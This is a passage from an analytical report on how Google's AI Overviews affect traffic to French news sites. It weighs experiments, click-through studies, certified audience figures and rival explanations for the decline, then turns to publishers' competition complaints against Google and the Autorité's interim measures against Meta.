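Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of the summaries directly. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant installed an extension for the desktop version of Google's Chrome browser, which recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

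1. 396 people used Google as usual, with summaries.
2. 374 people used Google without summaries. The extension removed each summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
3. 295 people got AI Mode whenever they searched.

The first two groups made 70,132 searches. Google showed a summary, or would have shown one, on about 42% of them. On those searches, people who saw the summary made an average of 0.38 organic clicks, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people whose summary was hidden. The count covers links to outside sites anywhere on the page, including the summary's own citations.

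The share of searches without an organic click was 54% without the summary and 72% with it, an increase of a third. PPC Land reports that a June revision raised the two main results slightly, to 39.8% fewer organic clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches.

People who see many summaries may differ from people who see few. For instance, they may ask longer questions or be less inclined to click on anything. Random assignment should roughly even out such differences, and the groups were similar in age, trust in AI and earlier browsing.

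On searches where Google had no summary to show, the extension changed nothing, and the two groups clicked almost equally often (0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search). If people in the second group had simply been keener to click, they should have clicked much more on these searches too. Over 95% of participants in both groups said they had noticed no change to the page or were unsure, so few could have altered their behaviour because of it.

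The experiment leaves out much of what French publishers need to know. It did not cover phones, and it lasted only two weeks, which is too short to show whether people's habits change. The published results combine all websites and do not show news sites separately. The AI Mode group clicked much less than the others, but many of its members quit or found ways around the extension, so those who remained were no longer a random sample.

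In the experiment, hiding a summary at the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, but hiding one lower down had no effect. More than 80% of the summaries in the experiment were at the top, compared with about two-thirds of those SE Ranking found in France in August, so the average French summary may reduce clicks by less than those in the experiment. But Google chooses the position, and it may put summaries lower down on searches where people would click anyway.

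Most headlines give the loss only for searches with a summary. The table applies the April figures to 100 typical searches, assuming that summaries have no effect on searches without them.

| Searches | Clicks with summaries hidden | Clicks with summaries shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with a summary | 25.6 | 16.0 | −38% |
| 58 without a summary | 36.5 | 36.5 | None |
| All 100 | 62.1 | 52.5 | −15% |

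A publisher's own loss depends on how often its readers' searches bring up a summary.

### Studies of click-through rates

The other click studies compare searches with a summary to searches without one, but don't randomly assign people to either group. The German search-data company SISTRIX analysed more than 100 million keywords and found summaries on about 20% of them. The first ordinary result had a click-through rate of 27% without a summary and 11% with one, which is 59% lower.

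That drop applies only to the top link. According to mind Media, the share of results pages that produced any organic click fell from 57% to 33%. This 42% decline is close to the experiment's result. Agarwal and Sen also found the largest loss at the top-ranked result, so measuring only that result overstates the loss for the whole page.

SISTRIX estimated that German websites lose 265 million clicks a month to AI Overviews. That is a loss of about 8% if a fifth of searches have a summary and the rest keep their usual click rate, because 100 searches then produce about 52 clicks instead of 57.

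Ahrefs, which sells search software, also measured clicks on the top link. It reported a 34.5% drop across 300,000 keywords in April 2025 and a 58% drop in later work. Because both figures cover only the top link, they can't be used to estimate how many visits a newspaper that usually ranks fourth will lose.

In an earlier American study, published in July 2025, the Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 adults. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only about 1% of the time, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a paper based on the same panel.

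Google does not choose at random which searches get a summary, which weakens these comparisons. Even without AI, a search for how long to boil an egg would have produced fewer clicks than a search for "Le Monde", because the first person may be happy with a one-line answer, while the second almost certainly wants to open the site.

The experiment suggests that this problem may be fairly small. When the summaries were hidden, searches that would have shown one averaged 0.61 clicks, compared with 0.66 for other searches. But this was a single American sample, and the mix of searches may differ in Germany.

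The evidence closest to France comes from Le Temps, a French-language Swiss newspaper with about half its audience in France. Bérengère Farcot, its head of marketing and audience, told mind Media that the click-through rate on a news query fell 40%, from 7.2% to 4.3%, when a summary appeared. Only about 13.5% of the paper's news queries had a summary, so if those queries were otherwise typical, the paper lost about 5% of its clicks from news searches.

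Farcot said the paper's total traffic had stayed stable, partly because Discover sent more readers, and that there was no visible effect on advertising revenue. Le Temps is only one newspaper, and it publishes a lot of analysis and investigations, which are harder to replace with a summary. Farcot expected local papers and those that publish more practical information to suffer more.

### Falling traffic at news sites

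Phonandroid's *Les résumés IA de Google asphyxient les sites d’information* reports that Google search traffic to the news sites Chartbeat measures fell by 40.2% between summer 2025 and summer 2026, after a 21.9% fall the year before. That is a loss of 53% in two years, though Chartbeat's figures don't show the cause.

Traffic from Discover also fell by 34.3% in the second year. Google has begun to put AI summaries in Discover outside Europe, which may explain part of the fall, but changes in how Google selects articles could also reduce traffic from both services. Chartbeat noted that 2024 was an unusually busy year for elections, so some decline in 2025 was likely in any case.

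Small publishers did much worse than large ones. In the two years to March 2026, sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their Google search traffic, while those with more than 100,000 lost 22%. If the summaries caused much of the decline, a small French site could lose a far larger share of its traffic than the average site.

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tried to separate the effect of the summaries from other changes. They compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, which the summaries presumably did not yet affect. Search traffic to the English articles fell substantially relative to the others. This supports the experiment with data from the real launch, though an encyclopedia is easier to summarise than a newspaper, and something else could have affected English traffic at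 the same time.

British figures show that guides are most at risk. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) reports that Google referrals to eight publishing groups fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. News publishers lost about 5%, and consumer and business titles lost 18%. Traffic to guides fell by more than 20%, while traffic to opinion pieces rose by 4%. Prisma Media saw a similar gap between news and evergreen content in France after July, according to Journal du Net's *Baisse de trafic des médias français*.

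The headline forecast that the traffic would halve by the third quarter of 2027 is much less reliable. It assumes that the 7.1% drop repeats every quarter for more than two years. Travel traffic rose by 22% in the same period, perhaps because people plan holidays in spring, so one quarter's change is a poor basis for a long forecast.

The Reuters Institute's 43% is the fall in search traffic that publishers in a survey expected over the following three years, so it isn't a measurement either. Journal du Net attributes it to the institute's Digital News Report, published in June, but it comes from Newman's January 2026 report, *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions*, which also contained the Chartbeat data. Publishers whose search traffic had just fallen by a third had good reason to be pessimistic, but their answers can't confirm that the decline will continue.

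### Google's objections

Google's Elizabeth Reid wrote that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", Digiday reports. Her objection is fair if someone applies a 58% drop for one link, or a 38% drop on searches with a summary, to all of a site's traffic. The experiment still implies a 15% loss.

Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between people who saw summaries and people who did not, so they found no sign that extra searches made up for fewer clicks per search.

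The researchers also tested Google's claim that clicks from pages with summaries are of higher quality. In a ProMarket article, they report that the groups did not differ in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how often they left immediately. This contradicts the claim, though it does not show whether these visitors are more likely to subscribe.

Data from Piano, an analytics company that many French publishers use, partly support Google on subscriptions. Piano found that publishers' search traffic fell by 36% in 2025, while revenue from new subscriptions per search visitor rose by 31%. The readers who stopped coming had been less likely to pay. But publishers would still lose 16% of their new subscription revenue from search visitors, because for every 100 visitors they had before, they would now have 64, who bring in as much as 84 did.

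In the experiment, people whose summaries were hidden found search just as easy and its results just as good, which weakens any argument from Google that the summaries benefit users. GESTE and its partners made the same point in their launch-day statement.

### From search visits to total audience

A publisher's percentage loss of total visits is its percentage loss of search visits multiplied by search's share of the total. Dreyfus put that share at about half. If a newspaper gets 100,000 visits, 50,000 of them from search, and loses 30% of its search visits, it loses 15,000 visits, or 15% of its total.

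| Search's share of all visits | Total loss if search visits fall by 15% | Total loss if search visits fall by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 20% | 3% | 6% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 3% |

The lower shares are realistic for some French titles. Virginie Clève, a consultant who works with several French media groups, told mind Media that Discover supplies 75% to 90% of the traffic that editorial sites get from Google. If Google brings a site 70% of its visits and Discover accounts for 85% of those, ordinary search and Google News together bring about 10% of the site's total visits.

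Publishers also need to check whether a published share of traffic refers to visits or page views. Chartbeat puts search at 5% of page views, but about 40% of page views come from links within the same site. A reader who arrives from Google and then opens three more articles generates four page views, and only one counts as search traffic.

Readers from other sources can mask a loss from search. In Chartbeat's latest annual figures, total page views fell by about 3%, from 32 billion a month to 31.1 billion, as more readers came directly or through links in private messages. The number of regular readers held steady, but the number of new ones fell by 14%. A newspaper that relies on search to find future subscribers could therefore lose more than the fall in its total traffic suggests.

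## What has happened to French news traffic since the launch?

French general news sites had about 22% fewer visits in September 2026 than in September 2025. Google's summaries probably caused part of that fall, but traffic had started to drop in April, three months before the launch. The clearest losses since July are on evergreen content, where one large publisher lost more than 40% of its search traffic.

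### Certified visits in September

The 22% figure comes from ACPM's certified visits. The trade publication The Media Leader used ACPM's data to compare 40 news brands over a year, and Télé Satellite et Numérique's *Presse en ligne* (2026) relayed the results. Visits to websites fell by 22.9% and visits to apps by 9.4%. Combined visits fell by 20.8%, from 2.14 billion to 1.70 billion.

That article's figures compare the sites' visits in two Septembers, and France had no summaries for about ten of the twelve months between them. The headline nevertheless presents the drop of nearly a quarter as a loss since the summaries arrived.

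The table gives total visits, apps included, from ACPM's *Classement des marques numériques septembre 2026* (2026). Most of the yearly changes come from Journal du Net, Télé Satellite et Numérique and *AI Overviews* (2026), an article by the Paris web agency DualMedia. Franceinfo's yearly change is calculated from ACPM's figure and the 210 million visits that Radio France (2025) gave for September 2025.

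| Title | Visits in September 2026 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ouest-France | 191.9 million | −9.5% |
| L'Équipe | 168.7 million | −28.1% |
| Le Figaro | 167.2 million | −21.7% |
| Le Monde | 151.9 million | −19.6% |
| Franceinfo | 149.0 million | −29% |
| BFM TV | 121.3 million | −28.2% |
| Libération | 22.4 million | −32.5% |
| Le Point | 12.0 million | −51.6% |
| L'Express | 6.4 million | −43.8% |

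Google launched the summaries for all these titles on the same day. Some titles depend on search far more than others, which would explain part of the range from 9.5% to 51.6%, but such a wide range also suggests that individual titles had problems of their own.

App visits offer a rough check on Google's role, because people open apps without searching. Franceinfo lost 32.9% of its website visits but only 9.9% of its app visits. Le Parisien lost 43.5% of its website visits and 19.3% of its app visits. If readers had just lost interest in the news, visits to sites and apps should have fallen about equally, so much of the loss seems to come from the channels that lead people to websites. These include Google Discover and ordinary search rankings as well as AI Overviews. But app users are also an outlet's most loyal readers, so their visits would probably fall more slowly in any case.

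### Was September 2025 unusually busy?

A drop in traffic measured from September 2025 may look larger because that month was exceptional: the French government lost a confidence vote and fell. On 10 September, the ten most visited news brands had between 0% and 43% more visits than on the previous five Wednesdays, according to ACPM's *CP Vote de confiance chute du gouvernement Bayrou* (2025). But four of those Wednesdays were in August, when many readers were on holiday, which may have made the increase look larger too.

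The crisis seems to have had little effect on traffic over September as a whole. ACPM's *Les tendances des médias numériques en 2025* (2026) lists July, August and October as the year's three busiest months for general and business news. Le Monde's yearly decline implies about 189 million visits in September 2025, almost the same as its monthly average of 188.2 million for the year (ACPM, *Bilan numérique 2025*). Le Figaro's September traffic was also close to its average.

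L'Équipe, a sports daily, is an exception. Its yearly decline of 28.1% implies about 235 million visits in September 2025, well above its average of 207 million. Compared with that average, its visits are down 18.6%.

Comparisons for October will need more care, since October 2025 was one of the busy months and any decline from it will look worse.

### Before and after 22 July

A yearly comparison combines the effect of the summaries with everything else that affected traffic over those twelve months. Several companies have compared shorter periods around the launch.

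Ahrefs compared Search Console data from 963 domains for the 28 days before the launch and the nine days after it, DualMedia reports. The median click-through rate fell by 5.7% and the median number of clicks by 8.8%. Clicks fell more than the click-through rate, probably because people also searched less in late July, during the French summer holidays. Domains ending in .fr lost a median of 12.3% of their clicks.

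The loss was much larger on domains where more than 20% of queries brought up a summary. Their median click-through rate fell by 23.1%. When Ahrefs compared these domains with a control group, the estimate rose slightly, to 24.8%. If click-through rates had dipped generally over the summer, the comparison would have lowered the estimate, so the holidays do not explain this result.

Ahrefs's data cover only nine days, and Google took about a week to roll out the summaries. Ahrefs therefore counted many searches made before users could see one, so the full effect may be larger. The panel also extends well beyond the press.

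Prisma Media, a magazine publisher, compared its traffic in the 78 days before and after 22 July, according to Journal du Net. It counted visits from Google Search and Discover separately and corrected for the season. Search traffic fell by 5% to 20% for articles on business news, television and women's interests, and by more than 40% for evergreen content such as general knowledge and spelling.

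Maël Montarou, then in charge of partnerships and AI at Prisma, said that impressions had not changed and that a lower click-through rate explained the fall in traffic. An AI summary should produce this pattern. If Google had dropped Prisma's pages from its results, impressions should have fallen too. But a page that slips from first place to fourth can keep its impressions and still lose clicks, so ruling out a ranking change would also require data on Prisma's average positions.

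Prisma gave only broad ranges, and it is hardly neutral because it won damages from Google in June. But its figures are hard to dismiss because they compare the same publisher's search traffic over nearly equal stretches of the year and show the largest loss where summaries are most likely to appear.

Axeptio, which makes cookie-consent software, counted human visitors to 5,372 French sites of all kinds for Journal du Net. The average site had 7.5% fewer visitors in the three months after 22 July than in the three months before. Health sites lost 12.1%, travel 11.5%, financial services 10.4%, education 6.1% and retail 5.5%. News was not among the five sectors.

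Axeptio did not adjust for seasonal changes in traffic. One of its managers argued that holidays could not explain the fall because travel sites lost visitors in summer, their busy period. But people often choose a July or August holiday in May or June, so some of the travel sites' holiday traffic would fall in the earlier period.

Axeptio's other figures are stronger evidence. Google's share of visits to these sites fell from 56.7% to 52.9%, while the share from other search engines stayed at 2.9%. With a 7.5% loss overall, every 100 visits before the launch became 92.5. Roughly, visits from Google fell by 14%, from 56.7 to about 48.9, while visits from elsewhere stayed level, at 43.3 before and about 43.6 after. Almost all of the loss therefore came through Google.

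Axeptio acknowledged that it could not precisely isolate the effect of AI Overviews. Both Axeptio and Prisma date the change in traffic to 22 July or very soon after, which is slightly earlier than one would expect from a feature that took days to reach most users.

### What advertising data add

Pubstack, an advertising technology company, looked for the effect of AI Overviews by comparing online ad auctions on 62 French sites in July and August 2026 with those in the same months of 2025. Advertisers bid in these auctions for space on publishers' pages, and fewer page views usually mean fewer auctions.

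| Type of site | Change in auctions, July | Change in auctions, August |
|---|---|---|
| News | −10.8% | −15.6% |
| Special interest | −10.9% | −17.7% |
| Entertainment | −14.2% | −9.2% |

News sites were already well below the previous year in July, when the summaries were live for only the last ten days. The gap widened by almost five percentage points in August. Revenue per thousand auctions across the 62 sites changed much less, from 16.4% below the previous year to 17.1% below.

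Pubstack says it cannot tell from its data what caused these changes. It also left out every site whose auctions had risen or fallen by more than 30% over the two months, to avoid distortion from redesigns and similar events. That may have removed some of the sites that the summaries hurt most.

### Did British newspapers lose just as much?

The main evidence against blaming the launch comes from Nikos Smyrnaios's *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (2026), which used Similarweb's estimates to track traffic to seven French and six British general news sites from July 2025 to September 2026. Britain already had both AI features. Smyrnaios reasoned that if the July launch had caused a sudden drop in French traffic, French sites should have started to do worse than British ones.

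| Median change, September 2025 to September 2026 | Seven French titles | Six British titles |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | −22.1% | −26.6% |
| Visits from Google's unpaid results | −26.4% | −31.6% |

British titles lost more than French ones on both measures. The French losses ranged from 15.7% of all visits at 20 Minutes to 49.9% at Libération. In the monthly data, the French decline began in April rather than July.

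Smyrnaios links the April drop to an update of Google's ranking system between 27 March and 8 April. SISTRIX found that 239 French domains lost positions in the update and only 17 gained. Afterwards, French traffic stayed below British traffic, relative to each country's starting level.

This is good evidence that the summaries did not cause the whole yearly fall in France. It is much weaker evidence that they did no harm, because British sites had AI summaries throughout, so the comparison can't show what happens to news sites without them.

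A comparison with Britain could hide the effect of the French launch if Google also showed summaries on more British searches than the year before. For example, if changes unrelated to AI reduced newspapers' search visits by 10% in both countries, and the launch in France and the increase in Britain each removed 20% of the remaining visits, newspapers in both countries would lose 28% in total. The comparison would show no extra loss in France, even though the launch caused most of the French decline.

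Google showed AI summaries more often in some established markets over this period, including the United States, where Comscore found that the share of desktop searches with a summary rose by about half. If the same happened in Britain, the summaries may have caused part of the decline there.

The panel is also very small. The median of seven titles is the result of the fourth-ranked one, so one newspaper's redesign can shift it. French search traffic did worse than British search traffic by seven percentage points in July and ten in August, then better by about five in September. A lasting change to Google's results page would not normally produce a swing of 15 points in a month. Smyrnaios acknowledges that such variation makes it impossible to say which country did worse.

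All 13 titles are general news sites, and Google seldom summarises breaking news, so a similar study of recipe, health or grammar sites might produce different results.

### The 161 searches

Smyrnaios then looked at individual searches, which avoids some of these problems. He took 161 queries that brought visitors to three large French news sites and checked in July and again in September whether Google showed a summary for each.

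In July, queries with a summary accounted for 0.3% of the clicks in the sample. By September they accounted for 19.0%, or 24.7% if the set of queries is kept the same. Almost all of this came from searches for a brand or a service. Among those searches, queries with a summary accounted for 61.4% of clicks, compared with 2.9% among searches seeking information.

Only 12 of the 161 queries (7%) brought up a summary. They included "programme tv" (TV listings), "meteo paris" (Paris weather), "conjugaison" (verb conjugation), "pain perdu" (French toast), "tour eiffel" and company names such as Amazon and Airbnb, and none concerned the day's news. Deda reported a far higher rate, more than half, but popular searches would be expected to bring up fewer summaries.

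This still matters to a newspaper because pages like TV listings help pay for reporting that attracts fewer readers. In September, the query "programme tv" alone brought Le Figaro 361,000 clicks, compared with 260,000 from its ten biggest information queries combined.

Smyrnaios concludes that the summaries take this service traffic but largely do not affect news traffic. The data don't establish the first claim, because they show where summaries appeared but not how many clicks they took. Le Figaro still received 361,000 clicks from a search with a summary, and only a comparison with earlier months could show how many it had lost.

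The second half also needs some caution because the measure gives least weight to the searches where summaries have reduced clicks most. If a summary cuts the clicks on a query from 1,000 to 100, that query counts for only 100 in September's total. The sample of 161 popular queries also leaves out the thousands of rare, detailed questions for which Google shows summaries most often.

### Other reasons for the fall

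The rival explanations differ in when they began and in which visits they should affect.

| Possible cause | When it began | Visits it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| End of the municipal elections | Late March 2026 | All, including apps |
| Google's spring ranking update | 27 March 2026 | Search |
| Summer holidays | July 2026 | All, including apps |
| AI summaries | 22 July 2026 | Search, mainly where a summary appears |
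| Google's spam update | August 2026 | Search, perhaps mainly to service pages |
| Changes in Discover | At various times | Discover |

The municipal elections may also help explain the drop in April. Reuters Institute (2026) reports that news sites had much more traffic during the two rounds in March, and ACPM's *Communiqué spécial élections municipales 2026* (2026) found more sustained interest than at the 2020 elections. Some decline in April was therefore to be expected. But the elections don't explain why French traffic stayed low relative to British traffic after it should have returned to its usual level.

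The spring ranking update probably explains more of the yearly fall in traffic than of the break in late July. Prisma's baseline period began in May, Ahrefs's in late June and Axeptio's on 21 April, so all three compared traffic after the launch with traffic that the update had already reduced.

The August spam update is harder to rule out. Google uses such updates to demote pages that try to manipulate its rankings. Search Engine Journal reports that Florent Rimbert of APIG told the trade outlet Minted that this one made the data harder to interpret for sites that put service content on a subdomain. The spam update and AI summaries might both have reduced visits to a newspaper's shopping guides within the same few weeks. Ahrefs's nine-day period ended before August, so the update did not affect its result, but Prisma's and Axeptio's periods include the update.

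### The role of Discover

Discover supplies most of Google's traffic to many French news sites, so a modest change in Discover traffic can affect them more than a large change in search traffic. If Google sends a site 80 visits from Discover and 20 from search, the site loses six visits when search traffic falls 30% and eight when Discover traffic falls 10%. Someone who looks only at total traffic from Google could easily attribute a decline to the wrong product.

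Discover was already sending publishers fewer readers before the French launch. ECO's *Google Search cai 40% num ano como fonte de tráfego dos publishers* (2026) reports that Chartbeat measured a 34.3% drop in this traffic internationally in the year to July 2026, after a 6.6% drop the year before.

French publishers also face new competition from sites that publish AI-generated news. Geste, the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie and the news site Next studied 232 of these sites. By April 2026 they had 3.5 million visitors a day, 35% more than a year earlier, according to Journal du Net's *Près de 4 français sur 10 consultent des sites d'information générés par l'IA* (2026). They got 62% of their traffic from Google. Next had already found the sites among the top 1,000 in Google's Discover feed and in recommendations on Microsoft's MSN portal. Their growth may have taken readers from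 newspapers over the year, but it began too early to explain a sudden drop in July.

Montarou told Journal du Net that Discover increasingly favours publishers' YouTube and social media pages over their own sites. People who watch a newspaper's video on YouTube still see its work, but they aren't counted as visitors to its site.

Breaking-news sites have some protection from AI Overviews for now because they rely heavily on Discover and get less of their traffic from search. That protection would weaken if Google introduced AI summaries in Discover in France, as it already has in other countries. Mathieu Chapon of the search agency Peak Ace said this would be a "coup de massue" (a crushing blow) for news publishers.

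### Why did Le Monde see no sudden drop?

About seven weeks after the launch, Louis Dreyfus of the Le Monde group said that the group's audience had not fallen abruptly, apart from the usual seasonal changes. ACPM's figures later showed that Le Monde had 19.6% fewer visits in September 2026 than a year earlier.

Both can be true because Dreyfus was describing the weeks since the launch, while ACPM's figures cover a whole year. Le Monde has not published its monthly search traffic, but if its visits were, for example, already 15% below the previous year's level by early July, a further fall of about 5% would have brought the total decline to 19.6%. A loss of that size is easy to miss in August, when traffic is irregular.

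Le Monde also relies less on search than many titles do. Its apps supplied 36% of the group's traffic in August, according to Search Engine Journal. If search brings half of the remaining visits, in line with Dreyfus's estimate for large news sites, it supplies 32% of the total. A 15% loss of search visits, the average in the American experiment, would then reduce Le Monde's total visits by about 5%. The summaries would have had to eliminate about 60% of its search visits to cause the whole yearly decline.

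Dreyfus's other figures are weak evidence of the launch's effect. Le Monde gained 24,000 subscribers in July and another 24,000 in August, but they could have come from any source. Visits to its English edition, whose readers mostly live in countries that already had summaries, rose by 7% in the first half of 2026. But a site's total visits can rise even while summaries reduce its search traffic, if enough readers come from other sources.

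Other assessments made before the September figures were mixed. Rimbert said early reports from APIG's members showed no massive impact, although APIG had no combined figures. Jean-Paul Dietsch, who runs ACPM, saw no collapse in August's certified visits but thought the month too unusual to judge. The Media Leader estimated that traffic had fallen 17% a month after the launch, as Pubstack notes.

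### News, service pages and evergreen articles

The summaries seem to have had a small direct effect on news traffic so far. They rarely appeared on the news queries that Smyrnaios checked, and Prisma lost 5% to 20% of its search traffic on its more topical subjects. At the general news sites that Smyrnaios studied, between a third and almost half of all visits came from search. If such a site lost search traffic at Prisma's rates, its total visits would fall by about 2% to 10%. Other causes would then account for more than half of a 22% yearly decline.

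American data show the same trend over a longer period. *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) reports on a Define Media Group study of 15 national and local news brands. Between November 2024 and early 2026, the brands' web search traffic to breaking news rose by 2%, while their search traffic to evergreen content fell by 40%.

Service pages, such as TV listings and weather forecasts, are the most uncertain category. Summaries now appear on some of the searches that bring them the most readers, but someone who wants tonight's full schedule may still need to open the page. Dreyfus said that publishers in England, Italy and Spain had described losses of up to 50% in what he called service content. His examples were health, food and cars, where many articles are evergreen guides rather than listings or forecasts. The figure comes from conversations,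 not published data.

Evergreen articles have lost the most traffic. Prisma's loss of more than 40% is the best French evidence, and it is consistent with the American figures. A site that gets 80% of its visits from search and loses 40% of those search visits would lose almost a third of its total visits.

Ahrefs's results for health also suggest a large loss, but summaries may not explain all of it. Summaries appeared on 22.2% of the health queries in its French panel, and the click-through rate fell by 20.4%. If every query had started with the same number of impressions and clicks, and nothing had changed on queries without a summary, summaries would have had to remove about 92% of clicks where they appeared to account for that fall. The American experiment found a reduction of about 40%. Either the queries with summaries had supplied an unusually large share of the clicks, or something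 else was also lowering click-through rates on health sites.

### Data that could separate the causes

Google could measure the effect directly by hiding the summaries from a random group of users in France and comparing how often they and other users clicked through to news sites. The American researchers did this with a browser extension, but Google could include phones, follow people for months and report clicks to news sites separately.

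Publishers can better estimate the summaries' effect on clicks with their own Search Console data. They would need to record which searches bring up a summary and compare them with similar searches that do not, using only pages whose ranking has stayed the same. For example, the click-through rate might fall from 20% to 12% on searches with a summary and from 20% to 18% on the others. This suggests that the rate would have fallen to 18% even without the summaries. They would then account for the fall from 18% to 12%, a loss of a third, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would put the loss at 40%.

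Readers in Belgium and Switzerland could provide a second check, because they read many of the same articles and could already see summaries in French before 22 July. If a French newspaper's click-through rate dropped among readers in France but held steady among Belgian and Swiss readers, a general ranking update would be an unlikely explanation. Google might also have changed how often it shows summaries in Belgium and Switzerland, a weakness this comparison shares with the British one. But comparing readers of the same newspaper would remove the differences between newspapers that make the British panel so unstable.

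ACPM cannot use its certified figures to isolate the effect of AI Overviews, because it cannot link a visit to a particular Google feature. A group of publishers has collected more detailed data, using a common method to compare traffic, visibility and subscriptions before and after the launch, according to Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google* (2026). Sources close to the group say the publishers found widespread falls that varied greatly between sites and even between pages, but the group has not released the numbers.

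## What have publishers asked competition authorities to do?

Since the launch, French publishers have complained about Google to two competition authorities. APIG and the rights society DVP asked the Autorité to enforce the commitments Google made in 2022. Five other organisations complained to the European Commission, which was already investigating how Google uses publishers' content for AI. Neither authority had announced a decision by early December 2026.

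On 29 July, a week after the launch, DVP asked the Autorité to check whether AI Overviews and AI Mode complied with the commitments, according to *Bulletin Concurrence XVIII* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. APIG filed its own complaint on 11 August.

### APIG's complaint and Google's answer

APIG wants the Autorité to make Google keep its promises to negotiate in good faith, transparently and without discrimination, which APIG says Google has broken. In the statement quoted by Journal du Net, it objects to the way Google launched the services, not to the services themselves. It also says that the complaint does not rule out negotiation, and that its members would supply content for AI services if they could negotiate the permission and the price.

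The complaint is not public, and the statement gives no example of discrimination. It also does not mention Google's two promises about how press content is displayed, although Journal du Net had offered one of them as the reason for the long delay in France. The statement treats the lack of prior authorisation as a breach of the commitments, but the duty to obtain authorisation comes from the 2019 law. The commitments set rules for negotiating with publishers that ask to negotiate, so APIG's charge of bad faith fits them more easily than its charge that Google acted without permission.

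Google replied within a day, citing its updated payment method, the choice it gives publishers, its advance notice and the continuing talks. Each of these addresses a criticism the Autorité made in its 2024 decision on Bard, but none shows that publishers could negotiate the new terms, which APIG disputes.

The law firm's newsletter of 4 November mentions both French requests but no outcome for either. A month later, no hearing, decision or settlement had become public. The lack of a public outcome is weak evidence about the strength of the complaints, because the Autorité took seven months just to reach a hearing in its latest case on press payments, against Meta.

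APIG wants a decision similar to the one in the Meta case, according to Landauro's Reuters dispatch of 11 August. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes that decision as an order to draw up a payment plan and return to negotiations. The Autorité did order Meta to negotiate, but set no price or deadline for a deal.

### What Meta was accused of

Meta's first agreement with APIG, signed in December 2021, had two parts, one for Facebook and Meta's other existing services and one for Facebook News, a separate tab of headlines. Most of the money came from the Facebook News part. Meta closed the tab in France in December 2023, and the last part of the agreement expired on 31 January 2025. APIG's members have received nothing from Meta under the neighbouring right for the period since then.

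The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* describes four offers that Meta made for the next period. Meta based the first two on a two-week experiment in late 2024. It showed some French users plain blue links to news articles instead of the usual links with a picture and a headline, and measured how much less often they opened Facebook.

Meta then calculated a payment in steps. The real figures are secret, but if Facebook earned €1 billion a year in France and plain links reduced visits by 0.5%, Meta would value the richer links at €5 million. It counted only links posted by ordinary users, because it considered that publishers had already licensed their own posts for free by accepting Facebook's terms of service. If users' links supplied 40% of the value, €2 million would remain. If APIG's members accounted for half of the French press on Facebook, their starting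 figure would be €1 million. Meta then multiplied that figure by what it called a good-faith adjustment, but did not explain how it had chosen the number.

APIG could repeat this arithmetic but couldn't check the assumptions. Meta did not hand over the data behind the experiment or show that the sample was representative. At a meeting in February 2025, Meta read out the key figures, then blacked them out in the slides it sent afterwards. APIG waited more than nine months for the French revenue figures for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and received only ranges. When the Autorité heard the case on 20 April 2026, APIG still had no figures for impressions of its members' articles or clicks on them.

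Meta's first offer would have cut the total payment by 70% to 80%. In its third and fourth offers, Meta dropped the experiment and used the amount from the smaller part of the 2021 agreement, again without justifying the choice.

### The test for interim measures

The Autorité can impose interim measures before it has proved that a company broke the law. To do so, it must find that the conduct is likely to be illegal, that it causes serious and immediate harm, and that the measures go no further than the emergency requires. The harm can be to a single industry or to the company that complains.

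The Autorité de la concurrence found that Meta probably dominates the market for personal social networks and may have abused that position in two ways:

- **Unfair terms.** Meta imposed a method that publishers could not verify, and it left most of its services and most press content out of the calculation. A dominant company's terms can be unfair if they are not necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.
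- **Getting around the law.** The 2019 law requires platforms to give publishers the information they need to assess their payment. By withholding it or sending it late, Meta may have defeated the purpose of the law.

Meta called the case an ordinary commercial dispute and pointed out that it had raised its offers. The Autorité answered that making offers does not prove good faith if the other side lacks the data to propose a method of its own.

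Meta also denied responsibility for the press's financial crisis. It said it sent publishers few readers, while Google's share of their traffic had risen from 56% to 70% between January 2023 and June 2025. The Autorité replied that a platform's conduct need not be the only cause of a publisher's difficulties, so long as it makes them worse. It added that a platform that sends few readers does publishers more harm, because it keeps the advertising revenue from people who read the news without leaving the platform. Both replies would help APIG against Google.

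Google could not use Meta's defence about traffic, because Meta itself says Google is the press's largest source of visits. But the Autorité's second reply applies to Google only to the extent that summaries keep readers on the results page. It applies most to AI Mode, because that replaces the ordinary results altogether.

### What the Autorité ordered Meta to do

The orders took effect in July 2026 and last until the Autorité decides the full case:

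1. Meta must negotiate in good faith over press content on all its services. Any agreement must cover the period since 1 February 2025.
2. Within 15 days, Meta must supply revenue figures for 2024 and 2025, two years of monthly data on how people used APIG members' content, and the same data for all other content so that APIG can compare them. It must also explain what user data it collects when it shows press articles and how its display rules have changed since the 2019 law. APIG must first agree to keep the information confidential.
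3. Meta must not make the display of press content worse during the negotiations. It may improve its services or add new ones if this does not harm the publishers in the talks, directly or indirectly.
4. Meta must report on its compliance after four weeks and then every month.

APIG had also asked that Meta keep paying the old annual amount during the talks and reach an agreement within three months. The Autorité refused the first request because granting it would have prejudged the price, and the second because it had no legal power to force the two sides to agree.

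In its other decision that day, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026) upheld DVP's request for interim measures, almost a year after DVP filed it on 16 July 2025. According to the authority's press release, the main orders are the same in both cases.

### The court of appeal

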